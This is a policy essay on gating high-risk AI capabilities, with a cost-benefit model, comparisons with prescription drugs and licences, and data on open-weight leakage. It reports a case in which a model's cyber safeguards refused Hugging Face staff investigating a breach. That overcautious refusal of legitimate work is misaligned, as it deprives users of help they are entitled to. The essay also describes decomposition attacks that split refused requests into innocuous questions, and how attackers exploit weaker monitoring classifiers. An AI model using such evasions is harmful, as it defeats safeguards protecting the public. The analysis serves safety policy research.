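# Case-by-case authorisation for high-risk AI capabilities

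## What case-by-case authorisation means and who has proposed it

Case-by-case authorisation controls a risky AI capability without banning it, by requiring a named decision-maker to approve each request before the capability is used. Many medicines are controlled this way, since a pharmacist may supply them only on a doctor's prescription. In AI, the idea applies to dual-use capabilities, which serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or picking out a face in a live crowd.

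A security tester might ask a language model to write a program proving that a certain flaw in a web server can be exploited. Testers use these programs, called proof-of-concept exploits, to help companies with hundreds of reported flaws decide which to repair first. A criminal could build the same program into malware. Both could make the request in the same words, and both could say that the server's owner had hired them. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, which announces a programme for security workers, gives an even plainer example: "find vulnerabilities in my code". That request may come from somebody repairing their own software or from somebody who plans to break into software and falsely claims it as theirs.

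Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, describes a grey zone of requests whose harmfulness depends on who makes them and for what purpose. A provider that judges these requests by their text alone will allow some harmful ones and refuse some legitimate ones. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes one such false refusal at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, after OpenAI agents had broken into the company's systems, its staff wanted to investigate the breach with a model from the AI company Anthropic. The model's cybersecurity safeguards blocked the work, so the staff instead used an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run.

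A false approval lets a harmful request through. Wybitul is most worried about decomposition attacks, in which someone takes a question that any model would refuse, such as how to alter a virus so that the immune system misses it, and splits it into ordinary biology questions. Training a model to resist trick prompts does little against this, because the separate questions contain no trick. Inferring the user's purpose from the conversation doesn't help much either, because the user wrote the conversation and could have disguised that purpose.

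### The four choices behind a gate

A gate is a rule that closes a capability to everyone until a decision-maker, the gatekeeper, has approved a request to use or offer it. Familiar examples differ in four things that anyone designing a gate has to decide: what the gatekeeper approves (a product, a user, a purpose or a single use), who the gatekeeper is, what evidence counts, and how long approval lasts.

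| | What the gatekeeper approves | Who decides | Evidence | How long approval lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a drug or model before release | The product, for the whole market | A regulator | The maker's test results | Until the regulator withdraws it |
| Driving licence | A person | A state agency | An exam and proof of identity | Years |
| Prescription | One patient's use of one drug | A doctor | The patient's condition and history | Until the prescribed supply runs out |
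| Search warrant | One search of one place | A judge | A sworn statement of the grounds | Days |

The top row is product approval, which permits a product's release but leaves open who may use it afterwards. A driving licence gives standing access, since its holder may drive repeatedly within set limits without asking anyone. A warrant is per-use authorisation, which covers one specific use and lapses when that use ends. A prescription is similar to a warrant, though a repeat prescription is closer to standing access than a single one is.

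Many AI schemes that people call gates grant standing access. In *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI reviews every application, weighing the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely. An approved tester then works within the approved scope. OpenAI therefore decides case by case who gets access, but does not approve each exploit. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, an October 2026 proposal, has the same structure. It requires registration, identity checks and monitoring as capability rises, so that an identifiable person is accountable for the use.

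The reason to approve users rather than individual requests is mostly volume. A tester may send a model hundreds of requests in a day, and no human reviewer could keep up at a tolerable price. The drawback is that anyone who steals a user's password gets all of that user's access. Per-use authorisation looks more practical where uses are few and physical. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which deals with AI systems that plan and run research, recommends tying access to verified users and purposes, and also requiring human sign-off for high-risk experiments.

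### The access-control framework

Wybitul's paper gives the most explicit design for a gate inside a language model. It borrows the idea of access control from computer security, where a system checks a user's permissions before letting them open a file, and applies the same check to kinds of knowledge.

1. Experts divide the sensitive knowledge of a field into content categories. Growing a dangerous pathogen, for example, breaks down into obtaining it, cultivating it, purifying it and running the special equipment. For each piece the experts estimate how often it serves harmless and harmful ends, and assign a risk level.
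2. The provider attaches a form of verification to each category. In Wybitul's illustration, basic biology is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and knowledge of viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate.
3. A user asks a question and the model starts to answer. Software classifies the answer as the model produces it.
4. If the answer falls into a restricted category, the system looks up whether the user holds the matching credential.
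5. A user with the credential gets the answer. A user without it gets a refusal that names the missing verification. When the classification is uncertain, the provider can instead log the exchange and put the answer through a safety review before releasing it.

Grey-zone answers are therefore withheld by default. Someone attempting a decomposition attack would need a real credential to get the restricted pieces, and clever wording would no longer be enough.

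Wybitul argues that the scheme is a strict improvement for requests that providers already refuse, because a legitimate user can either accept the refusal, as now, or go through verification to get the answer. This argument holds for users, but it holds for safety only if verification keeps out nearly everyone with bad intentions, since each false approval releases something that the provider used to withhold. Wybitul accepts this condition and expects providers to set requirements strict enough to meet it.

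Requests that providers currently answer are a harder case, because any new check burdens legitimate users. To put an upper bound on that burden, Wybitul considers a badly calibrated system that requires verification for every question involving pathogens. Using Anthropic's data on how people use its models, he estimates that 0.85% of queries would face the extra step. For comparison, he cites a rate of about 0.5% for queries that Constitutional Classifiers wrongly refuse. These are blocking classifiers, programs that detect requests of a restricted kind and stop the model from answering. But the extra checks would fall mostly on people who work with pathogens, and might apply to most of what they ask. An identity check costs under two dollars per user, once, but a biosafety certificate is harder to obtain, and some countries have no equivalent. Wybitul suggests manual approval for researchers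 in those countries. He also concedes that linking real names to questions creates a risk of surveillance, and that some harmful projects may consist entirely of steps that harmless work also requires.

Another gap is that a credential establishes who is asking but not why, and the dilemma depended on both. A certified virologist with bad intentions passes every check. The system reviews each answer, but it relies on a standing permission rather than one granted for that request.

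The classification step is also unproven. Training a separate model for each set of permissions would be robust, since the forbidden knowledge would be absent, but a provider might have to maintain dozens of models. A separate classifier that monitors the output is quick to deploy, but it is often weaker than the model it monitors because it has to run fast, and attackers can exploit the difference. Wybitul instead suggests concentrating each category of knowledge in a module of the model and using that module's activation to trigger the permission check. An attacker who kept the module inactive to avoid detection would lose the knowledge stored in it.

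In 2025 that idea was entirely theoretical. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) has since tested a related method, called GRAM, on models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In one experiment the researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model on web text, code and scientific papers, with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as separable domains. They report that GRAM gave a better trade-off between removing a chosen capability and preserving the rest than filtering the training data, fine-tuning a separate branch for each domain, or removing knowledge after training. This is progress on the step that looked most speculative, but commercial frontier models are far larger, and separating a capability cleanly doesn't improve the vetting of the people who may use it.

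### Vetting purposes, favouring defenders, licensing users

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) suggest that developers consider an applicant's purpose when deciding whether to grant access to a dual-use capability. The developer would first write a policy on which uses deserve access. Applicants would then submit a statement of intended use, much as some universities require scientists to submit dual-use research protocols for review. The developer would also vet applicants as a bank vets customers, using government-issued identification and lists of known terrorists, and could read their past queries.

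A statement of purpose is easy to write, so the scheme relies on enforcement after approval. Shah and colleagues want the developer to check over time that a user's queries match the stated intention, watch for sudden changes in activity, and penalise evasion. They point to banking, where customers split up transactions to stay below the $10,000 at which banks must report, much as decomposition attacks split a harmful request into separate questions. The authorities responded by making the splitting of transactions itself a crime.

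Shah and colleagues describe two technical arrangements. A developer can offer everyone the full model and check permissions only when a user tries to use the restricted capability, or can give the public a model without that capability and keep the full one behind a separate, secured connection. Checking on demand lets more people use the full model, but the system has to recognise restricted requests. Shah and colleagues call the area "emerging" and present both arrangements as options, without testing how well they work.

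Differential access addresses a different worry, that restrictions will hurt defenders more than attackers. Its proponents, who write about cybersecurity, point out that attackers can use open-weight models, steal a restricted one or build their own, while law-abiding defenders go without. Under their proposal, a developer would rate a model's cyber skills on a scale that runs up to those of a well-resourced nation state, and the highest score in any area would set the access policy. The developer would offer weak capabilities to everyone and actively promote them to defenders, give tiered access to intermediate ones, and keep the strongest closed by default while still giving a small number of defenders access.

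In a typical tiered version, makers of operating systems and major security vendors get the model with few safeguards, smaller trusted firms and researchers get some of its abilities, and the public gets a version that blocks dual-use requests. The tester with the web server would probably be in the middle tier, and could generate a proof-of-concept exploit but not a detailed plan for attacking a named target. For the most dangerous systems, proponents suggest giving outsiders no access to the model. Its owner would instead run simulated attacks for them and share the findings.

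Unlike Wybitul's framework, in which a credential shows that the applicant is trustworthy, differential access also considers how much the applicant's work protects others. This criterion leaves hospitals, schools and water utilities poorly placed to qualify, even though attackers often target them. Proponents therefore suggest favouring suppliers whose products protect such places. That may be sensible, but it gives the developer a great deal of discretion, and *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that with a fully closed model, the defensive benefit can depend on a vendor's private decisions about whom to admit.

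The proposed AI driver's licence would apply to many more people. Anyone wanting to use an advanced system (one in the high-risk category of the European Union's AI Act) would take an online course of roughly five to twelve hours, pass an exam and show identification. An international body such as the standards organisation ISO would set the syllabus, independent organisations would issue the licences, and national governments would audit them and penalise companies that served unlicensed users. A single class of licence would cover every such system and stay valid indefinitely unless new models made retraining necessary.

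This proposal relies entirely on standing access, and little evidence supports using it for this purpose. A course can make careless users more careful, but it will not stop a patient criminal, who can pass the exam like anyone else. The proposal leaves out background checks because they would slow adoption and raise costs. The Act's high-risk category is also an awkward fit because it depends on the area in which people apply a system, such as healthcare or law enforcement, so a general-purpose model that writes excellent exploits could fall outside it. Some occupational licences have also done more to keep out competitors than to protect the public.

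### Why an "FDA for AI" usually means something else

Another common medical comparison in public debate is with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually mean product approval. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, attributes the agency's power to its control over market entry. A drug company bears the burden of proving that its product is safe and effective before selling it. Applied to AI, this kind of approval would determine whether a model may be sold, not whether a particular tester may have a particular exploit.

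Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, doubts that FDA-style approval would carry over easily to frontier AI. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) defines approval regulation as the power to make firms run experiments before marketing a product, combined with the power to decide from the results whether it may be sold. Each power depends on conditions that drugs meet but frontier models may not.

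A drug is a stable product, so regulators can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took the same molecule. A developer can modify an AI model cheaply, and someone must decide which variants count as new products. With a broad definition, the regulator receives more applications than it can handle and misses dangers, while a narrow one lets dangerous variants escape review. It is also harder to identify the responsible firm, since the companies that deploy a model, and perhaps alter it, are often different from the one that built it.

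Carpenter's deepest objection is that there is no agreed list of the harms frontier AI could cause, let alone estimates of their probability. Pharmacologists, by contrast, can draw on a century of work. They know to look for liver damage, can measure it, and can estimate how often it will occur. The remaining difficulty is that a laboratory might develop a model without any regulator noticing, whereas a clinical trial is hard to hide. Even with drugs, oversight weakens after approval. Carpenter cites a study of medicines approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further research.

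He leaves open the possibility of product approval for AI. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that a few large firms may come to dominate, which would make their activity easier to see. Governments could also start with registration and reporting to learn whether anything stricter would work.

Authorising individual uses avoids part of this critique. The AI Now Institute notes that a general-purpose system is difficult to evaluate because nobody knows its full range of uses, but a gatekeeper considering one tester's request has only a single purpose to judge. The gatekeeper still needs to observe use, however. A provider can check requests while the model runs on its own servers, but once the parameters are public there is no request to approve. AI also lacks a profession of gatekeepers like medicine's prescribers, so the companies that sell the models have mostly taken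 on that job themselves. Carpenter observes that in medicine, licensed prescribers and the threat of lawsuits govern what happens to a drug after approval, and that these institutions developed alongside the FDA but largely apart from it.

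## A model of when a gate prevents more harm than it costs

A gate keeps some legitimate users away, and its decisions cost money to make. It is worth having only if the harm it prevents is larger than those two costs combined. The model below expresses all three in money and compares a gate with open access, under which anyone may use the capability without asking. The inputs are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates for any real capability.

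> Net gain = harm prevented − legitimate benefit lost − cost of deciding requests

The harm a gate prevents is the number of harmful requests, times the harm each would do, times the share the gatekeeper refuses, times (1 − leakage). Leakage is the share of refused harmful users who obtain an equivalent capability elsewhere. If the gatekeeper refuses ten criminals and five of them download an equally capable open-weight model, leakage is 50% and the gate has prevented five crimes.

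Legitimate users lose out in two ways. Some never apply, because applying takes too much time or money or means giving up too much privacy (deterred use). Others apply and are refused (false refusals). The loss from each is the value the use would have had. The last term is the number of requests that reach the gatekeeper times the cost of deciding one. Since most applicants are legitimate, nearly all of that money goes to reviewing people who pose no danger.

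### A worked example

Suppose people want to use a capability 1,000,000 times in a year. Of those uses, 100 are harmful and would each do $1m of damage, while the legitimate ones are worth $50 each. The gatekeeper refuses 80% of the harmful requests. The gate deters 5% of legitimate users, and the gatekeeper wrongly refuses 5% of the rest. Each decision costs $20.

1. The gatekeeper refuses 80 harmful requests, which would have done $80m of damage. At 50% leakage, the gate prevents $40m of it.
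2. The gate deters about 50,000 legitimate uses. Of the 950,000 that remain, the gatekeeper refuses about 47,500. Together these 97,500 lost uses were worth $4.9m.
3. The gatekeeper decides about 950,000 requests, which costs $19.0m.

The gate therefore gains about $16m. With other rates of leakage the costs stay the same and only the harm prevented changes.

| Leakage | Harm prevented | Legitimate benefit lost | Cost of deciding | Net gain |
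|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $80m | $4.9m | $19.0m | +$56m |
| 50% | $40m | $4.9m | $19.0m | +$16m |
| 70% | $24m | $4.9m | $19.0m | about zero |
| 90% | $8m | $4.9m | $19.0m | −$16m |

Most of the cost comes from deciding requests, not from lost use. If a decision cost $2 instead of $20, the gate would break even at about 92% leakage. A $2 check would probably catch fewer criminals, but at 50% leakage it has to stop only 14 of the 100 harmful requests to cover its costs, while the $20 review has to stop 48. Researchers have measured both kinds of cost in medicine, where prescription rules reduce use and insurers' approval rules create paperwork, so in some fields measurements could replace the guesses of 5% and $20.

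The model leaves out the time that applicants spend on their applications, which would cost another $9.5m at $10 each. It also assumes that a refused criminal doesn't try again. If the gatekeeper has an independent 80% chance of refusing each attempt, someone who applies three times has only a 51% chance of being refused every time, which would cut the gain at 50% leakage to under $2m. Identity checks help the gatekeeper recognise returning applicants. But legitimate users can find substitutes too, as Hugging Face's staff did when a gated model refused to help them investigate a breach, and the loss from a false refusal is then less than the full $50.

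### Who gets refused, and how many reviewers it takes

Harmful requests are so rare in this example that even a fairly accurate gatekeeper mostly refuses legitimate users. It refuses about 47,500 legitimate users and 80 harmful ones, so under 0.2% of refusals stop harm. At 50% leakage, half of those 80 people get what they wanted elsewhere, and the share falls to under 0.1%.

Statisticians call this a base-rate effect. The 5% error rate applies to 950,000 legitimate applicants and the 80% success rate to only 100 harmful ones, so the gate wrongly refuses 47,500 people and correctly refuses 80. For half of all refusals to be correct, the gatekeeper could wrongly refuse only about one legitimate applicant in 12,000. The gate can still be worthwhile, since preventing one harmful use is worth as much as 20,000 legitimate uses. But it would be hard to defend in public, because the people it wrongly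 refused can complain and nobody can point to the attacks that never happened.

At 15 minutes each, 950,000 decisions take 237,500 hours, enough work for about 140 full-time reviewers at about 1,700 hours a year each. The $20 fee allows $80 an hour for their pay, training, management and offices, which is modest for people who have to understand software exploits. Each reviewer would decide about 6,800 requests a year, wrongly refuse about 340 of them, and see a harmful request about once every 17 months.

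Standing access reduces the number of decisions. If each user makes 100 requests, the gatekeeper decides about 9,500 applications, at a cost of about $190,000. Even at 90% leakage, the gate would then prevent about $3m more harm than it costs, provided that vetting a person once stops as many harmful requests as vetting every request. That is a big assumption, because the reviewer sees a description of the applicant's work and not the exploit that the applicant later asks for.

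### How much harm justifies a gate, or a ban

A ban refuses everybody, so it needs no reviewers and stops all 100 harmful requests, apart from leakage, but it also gives up all $50m of legitimate benefit. The table compares the ban with the gate as the harm from each misuse rises. It uses open access as the zero baseline and assumes that a ban costs nothing to enforce.

| Harm per misuse | Gate, 50% leakage | Ban, 50% leakage | Gate, 90% leakage | Ban, 90% leakage |
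|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | −$14m | −$37m | −$22m | −$47m |
| $1m | +$16m | about zero | −$16m | −$40m |
| $5m | +$176m | +$200m | +$16m | about zero |
| $20m | +$776m | +$950m | +$136m | +$150m |

At 50% leakage, open access is best if each misuse does less than about $600,000 of harm, the gate is best from there to about $2.6m, and a ban is best above that. At 90% leakage, the boundaries rise to about $3m and $13m. Below the gate's range, reviewing everyone costs more than it saves, and above it, the harm from the 20 harmful requests that the gatekeeper approves by mistake outweighs the benefit to everyone else. With $20m of harm per misuse and 50% leakage, the gate does better than a ban only if the gatekeeper refuses more than 97% of harmful requests.

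Wybitul claims that gating is a strict improvement where providers already refuse a request, which compares the gate with a ban rather than with open access. In the example, replacing a ban with the gate restores about $45m of legitimate benefit, while decisions cost $19m. At $1m each and 50% leakage, the 20 false approvals do $10m of damage, so Wybitul's conclusion holds. At the same leakage, it fails above $2.6m each. His condition that verification must keep out nearly all adversaries becomes more demanding as the capability becomes more dangerous.

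An average can also mislead, because the model would give the same answer if the 100 harmful requests were 99 petty frauds and one attack that does almost $100m of damage. The actual result for that year would then depend on whether the one serious attacker was among the 80 or the 20.

### Open-weight models and leakage

The obvious substitute for a gated AI capability is an open-weight model, which may do little to stop misuse even before anyone tampers with it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks it received. If open-weight models do little to stop misuse, leakage depends heavily on how soon one of them can do what the gated model does.

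The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It matched open-weight models with closed ones of similar ability and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, in areas such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. It had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

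Price would not deter an attacker. One long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which performed worse.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from about three months to seven. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many tests of general capability, estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that this gap is slightly wider than in October 2025, whereas AISI found the gap narrowing in cybersecurity. For cyber skills alone, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days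 behind on 3 December.

These figures show when a substitute appears, not the leakage rate, which is the share of refused users who obtain one. A crude estimate of leakage assumes that no refused user finds a substitute before the open-weight model arrives, that all of them do afterwards, and that requests come in evenly over the year. A seven-month lag then means 42% leakage over the gate's first year, and the gate in the worked example gains about $23m. With a four-month lag, leakage is 67% and the gain shrinks to about $3m. With a 93-day lag, the gate loses about $3.5m.

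These totals assume that the gate stays in place all year. The gate prevents far more harm than it costs until the substitute arrives, after which it prevents nothing and still costs about $2m a month. In this model, a short lag is a reason to review the gate every few months and lift it once equivalents are freely available, but only a weak reason not to introduce the gate at all.

The lag also varies with the capability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, covers a test on 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The open-weight Kimi K3 turned none of them into an exploit that lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so for 20 on average. A gate on finished browser exploits might therefore have had little leakage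 in the summer of 2026, while a gate on finding ordinary bugs might have had a great deal. These differences may not last. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so good at exploiting flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls.

Also, having a copy of a large model doesn't mean being able to run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which covers a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox. Mozilla lists at least 64 specialised chips in its set-up for the model. The best open-weight model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top of the index that Mozilla used, a much bigger gap than four months of progress. Someone without the hardware to run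 a large model has to rent it from a hosting company, which could in principle refuse.

Delay has some value even when leakage is eventually total. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before attackers get similar tools. The worked example counts a leaked request as doing its full $1m of harm, but if the attack comes six months late, the owner may already have repaired the flaw. This benefit depends on defenders getting through the gate quickly, so they lose preparation time if the gate is slow or makes many false refusals.

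### Reviewers' attention

The 80% refusal rate assumes that reviewers read every request carefully. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, provides some evidence of how people handle a long series of mostly harmless requests. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's more recent *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an acceptance rate of 97%.

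A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands deserve approval. Anthropic therefore also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

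The testers had no code of their own at stake, and approving an assistant's command differs from judging a stranger's application. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making the automated check the default. Even so, the rate is so far below the worked example's 80% that a trained reviewer could do several times better and still fall short. With a refusal rate of 13.6%, the gate in that example would lose about $8m a year even with no leakage and no false refusals.

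Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the whole plans an agent presented for approval, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Users may simply have disliked more of the plans, but the difference suggests that people think harder about a few substantial decisions than about many small ones. If so, a gatekeeper who approves a project may exercise more judgement than one who approves each step of it. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

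Automated checks don't tire, but someone has to choose how strict they are. Anthropic built its check in two stages. A fast filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. When the same model then reconsidered the flagged actions, reasoning step by step, wrongful blocks fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real cases. Putting both pairs of error rates into the worked example shows that the right level of strictness depends on leakage. At 50% leakage, the stricter fast filter alone does better by about $1.4m, because the harm prevented by stopping more criminals outweighs the loss from refusing more legitimate users. At 90% leakage, the more lenient two-stage check does better by almost $3m.

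A gatekeeper could also use software to choose which requests a person reads. At the fast filter's error rates, about 81,000 requests would reach human reviewers instead of 950,000, few enough for a dozen people to handle. It is doubtful that this would work for customers' requests, because a command that deletes a database is visibly dangerous, but the wording of a request for an exploit reveals little about whether the request is dangerous.

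### Anderljung and Hazell on restricting capabilities

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, ask when restricting a capability is justified, given the alternatives. They describe a "Misuse Chain" in which someone obtains the capabilities needed for a harmful act and carries it out, the act harms people, and society responds. Policy can intervene at each point. For automated email fraud, it could limit access to the model, filter the messages before they reach anyone, or prosecute the sender.

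Anderljung and Hazell think that later interventions are usually better targeted, because by then the authorities can see what a person produced and how they used it. Criminal law mostly works this way, by punishing crimes after they happen. Restricting capabilities is blunter, but they argue that it is warranted when the other interventions are insufficient, the potential harm is high and a targeted restriction is available. For example, governments try to limit who has nuclear weapons because defence against them is difficult and retaliation risks escalation.

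The proposed "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" measures how well targeted a restriction is by multiplying two ratios. The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from use, which in the worked example is $100m over $50m, or 2. The Targetedness Ratio is the share of misuses that the restriction affects divided by the share of legitimate uses it affects, adjusted for how strongly it affects each. In the example, the gate affects 80% of misuses and 9.75% of legitimate uses, but 50% leakage halves its effect on misuses, so this ratio is about 4.1. The product is 8.2, so the gate prevents $8.20 of harm for every dollar of benefit that legitimate users lose.

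At 90% leakage the product is 1.6, so the gate still passes the equation's test, even though it loses $16m. The results differ because the equation leaves out the $19m spent on decisions. The gate looks worthwhile up to about 94% leakage under the equation, compared with 70% in the full model. Anderljung and Hazell do mention in their text that interventions can require significant funds, and say that severe harms justify paying more for a well-targeted one. But leaving this spending out of the equation matters most for case-by-case authorisation, because a human reviewer costs much more per request than a content filter.

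With some changes, their three conditions work better than the equation. The condition about other interventions affects the harm per misuse, which should be the harm that remains after patching, policing and other defences. Better defences can therefore make a gate no longer worthwhile. In the example with 50% leakage, if they halve the harm per misuse to $500,000, the gate goes from a gain of $16m to a loss of about $4m.

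A restriction isn't always worthwhile when the harm from misuse exceeds the benefit of legitimate use, because leakage reduces the harm that the restriction can prevent. In the worked example, misuse does twice as much harm as legitimate use does good, yet a ban produces no net benefit at 50% leakage and a net loss of $40m at 90%. Anderljung and Hazell say that if misuse outweighs legitimate use, it is good that a restriction may reduce a system's value to zero. Their example is DeepNude, an application that removed people's clothing in photographs. Their argument makes sense for a product with hardly any legitimate use, but not for one with substantial legitimate use and high leakage.

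Good targeting has a limited effect in the example. Even if the gatekeeper never refused a legitimate applicant, the gate would lose about $13.5m at 90% leakage, because the gatekeeper would still have to review everyone. False refusals and deterred use become important when each legitimate use is valuable. At 50% leakage, the gate costs more than it saves once a legitimate use is worth more than about $215, and a security test that prevents a break-in could easily be worth more than that.

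Anderljung and Hazell apply their argument to software that designs drugs. In 2021 two researchers reversed the setting that made one such program, MegaSyn, avoid toxic molecules. Within hours, on a 2015 laptop, it listed over 40,000 toxins, including some that it predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell suggest keeping such models on the provider's servers and blocking highly toxic results, with an approval process for people who need those results, such as researchers working on countermeasures. They consider this worthwhile even if some people could train their own model, because fewer people would be able to cause harm.

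The model supports that argument only if the reduction in harm exceeds the gate's cost. At 90% leakage, the gate in the worked example would break even if about one request in 3,350 were harmful, instead of one in 10,000. A narrow gate on requests for new nerve agents has a better chance of breaking even, because few people have any reason to make such requests, so each could receive more attention, and because a single misuse could do far more than $1m of harm. Its weak point is leakage, since the two researchers built their version from public data and software, and a skilled chemist whom the provider refused could do the same. Anderljung and Hazell therefore expect controls outside AI to matter more, such as requiring companies that synthesise chemicals to screen their orders, because a toxin has to be made before it can harm anyone.

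## Prescription-only medicines

Researchers can compare a medicine's sales and poisonings before and after a country starts requiring prescriptions for it. This gives evidence of how much use the requirement deters and how much harm it prevents.

In the United States, a new drug goes through four steps before it reaches a patient.

1. The FDA approves the product for sale.
2. The FDA puts the drug in a class, either over-the-counter, which anyone may take off the shelf, or prescription-only.
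3. A doctor or another licensed practitioner assesses the patient and authorises a particular drug, dose and quantity.
4. A pharmacist checks the prescription and supplies the drug.

The federal statute (text on govinfo) restricts a drug to prescription if its toxicity, the way patients use it or the precautions it needs make it unsafe without a practitioner's supervision. The FDA can also impose the restriction when it approves the drug. Almost every new drug starts as prescription-only, and its maker may apply some years later to sell it without a prescription (Reilly, *The FDA and Plan B*, 2006).

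### How the American system began

Until 1938, an American could buy any drug except certain narcotics without seeing a doctor. Temin (1979), in *The Origin of Compulsory Drug Prescriptions*, traces the prescription requirement to regulations the FDA issued that year. Congress had just passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The Act required makers to print adequate directions for safe use on their labels. It did not create a class of prescription-only drugs, and the House committee that recommended it denied any intention "to restrict in any way the availability of drugs for self-medication".

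The FDA created the class through an exemption. A maker could leave out directions for the public if it marked the drug for sale on prescription only and wrote its instructions in language that a layperson would not understand. A pharmacist who then sold the drug without a prescription broke the law. *Part III* of the FDA's official history explains that officials believed no label could make some drugs, such as the early antibacterials called sulfas, safe for patients to use alone. By 1941 the agency had put about 30 categories of drug on the prescription list, according to Mitchell's *Deregulating Mandatory Medical Prescription* (1986).

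Historians disagree about who wanted compulsory prescriptions. In *Revisiting "the Origins of Compulsory Drug Prescriptions"*, Marks (1995) used the FDA's administrative records to dispute the view that the agency acted arbitrarily. Marks argues that the drug industry proposed the regulations and the FDA agreed to them, and that people at the time understood the reasons for restricting certain drugs.

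Reilly reports that drug makers earned higher profits on prescription sales, and so put the prescription label on many drugs that patients could safely have used by themselves. Pharmacists couldn't tell which labels reflected a real danger, and they often sold the safer drugs without a prescription anyway. In 1944 the FDA introduced a test of whether experts generally recognised a drug as safe and effective for use without a doctor's supervision. Makers still applied the test to their own products, and the FDA could act only afterwards.

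Congressman Carl Durham and Senator Hubert Humphrey, both pharmacists, wanted one official list instead. Their 1951 bill would have had the head of the FDA's parent agency write it. When a congressman asked him how to determine whether a drug needed a prescription, he said it was "just a matter of someone's judgment". He also admitted that an administrator might be able to restrict even aspirin. Drug makers objected to so much discretion, and the House removed the list from the bill. Congress passed the Durham-Humphrey Amendment later that year. It required a prescription for any drug that was unsafe without supervision, but still left the initial classification to drug makers. The FDA took over that decision after 1962, when Congress required it to approve new over-the-counter drugs.

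Most AI companies now classify their own products, much as drug makers did in the 1940s. But AI companies' incentives may be the opposite of the drug makers', because a company that sells access loses money by restricting it.

The FDA can also take a drug out of the prescription class, as it did with ibuprofen in 1984 and with nicotine gum and patches in 1996. Until 1996, an American smoker needed a doctor's approval to buy nicotine gum but not to buy cigarettes. An approval requirement like that can do harm even if every decision is correct, because the people it deters may keep using something more dangerous.

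Over-the-counter approval was harder to obtain for Plan B, an emergency contraceptive. A woman has to take it within 72 hours of intercourse, and waiting for a doctor's appointment can use up much of that time. By May 2006, more than three years after the first application, the FDA had not reached a final decision. One of its stated concerns was that easier access would lead teenagers to have more sex and use fewer condoms. Reilly argues that the agency may weigh such social harms only if they are quantifiable, generally accepted as harms and reasonably probable, and that these were not reasonably probable.

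### What a prescription costs and what it buys

A patient who needs a prescription pays for the drug and also spends time and money seeing a doctor. In *By Prescription Only ... or Occasionally?*, the economist Sam Peltzman compares this extra burden to a tax on strong drugs, which by itself should reduce their use. But the visit also gives the patient expert advice about which drug to take and how to take it. AI gatekeepers don't usually offer similar advice. A company that approves a security tester's application gives the tester access to a model without advising on the work.

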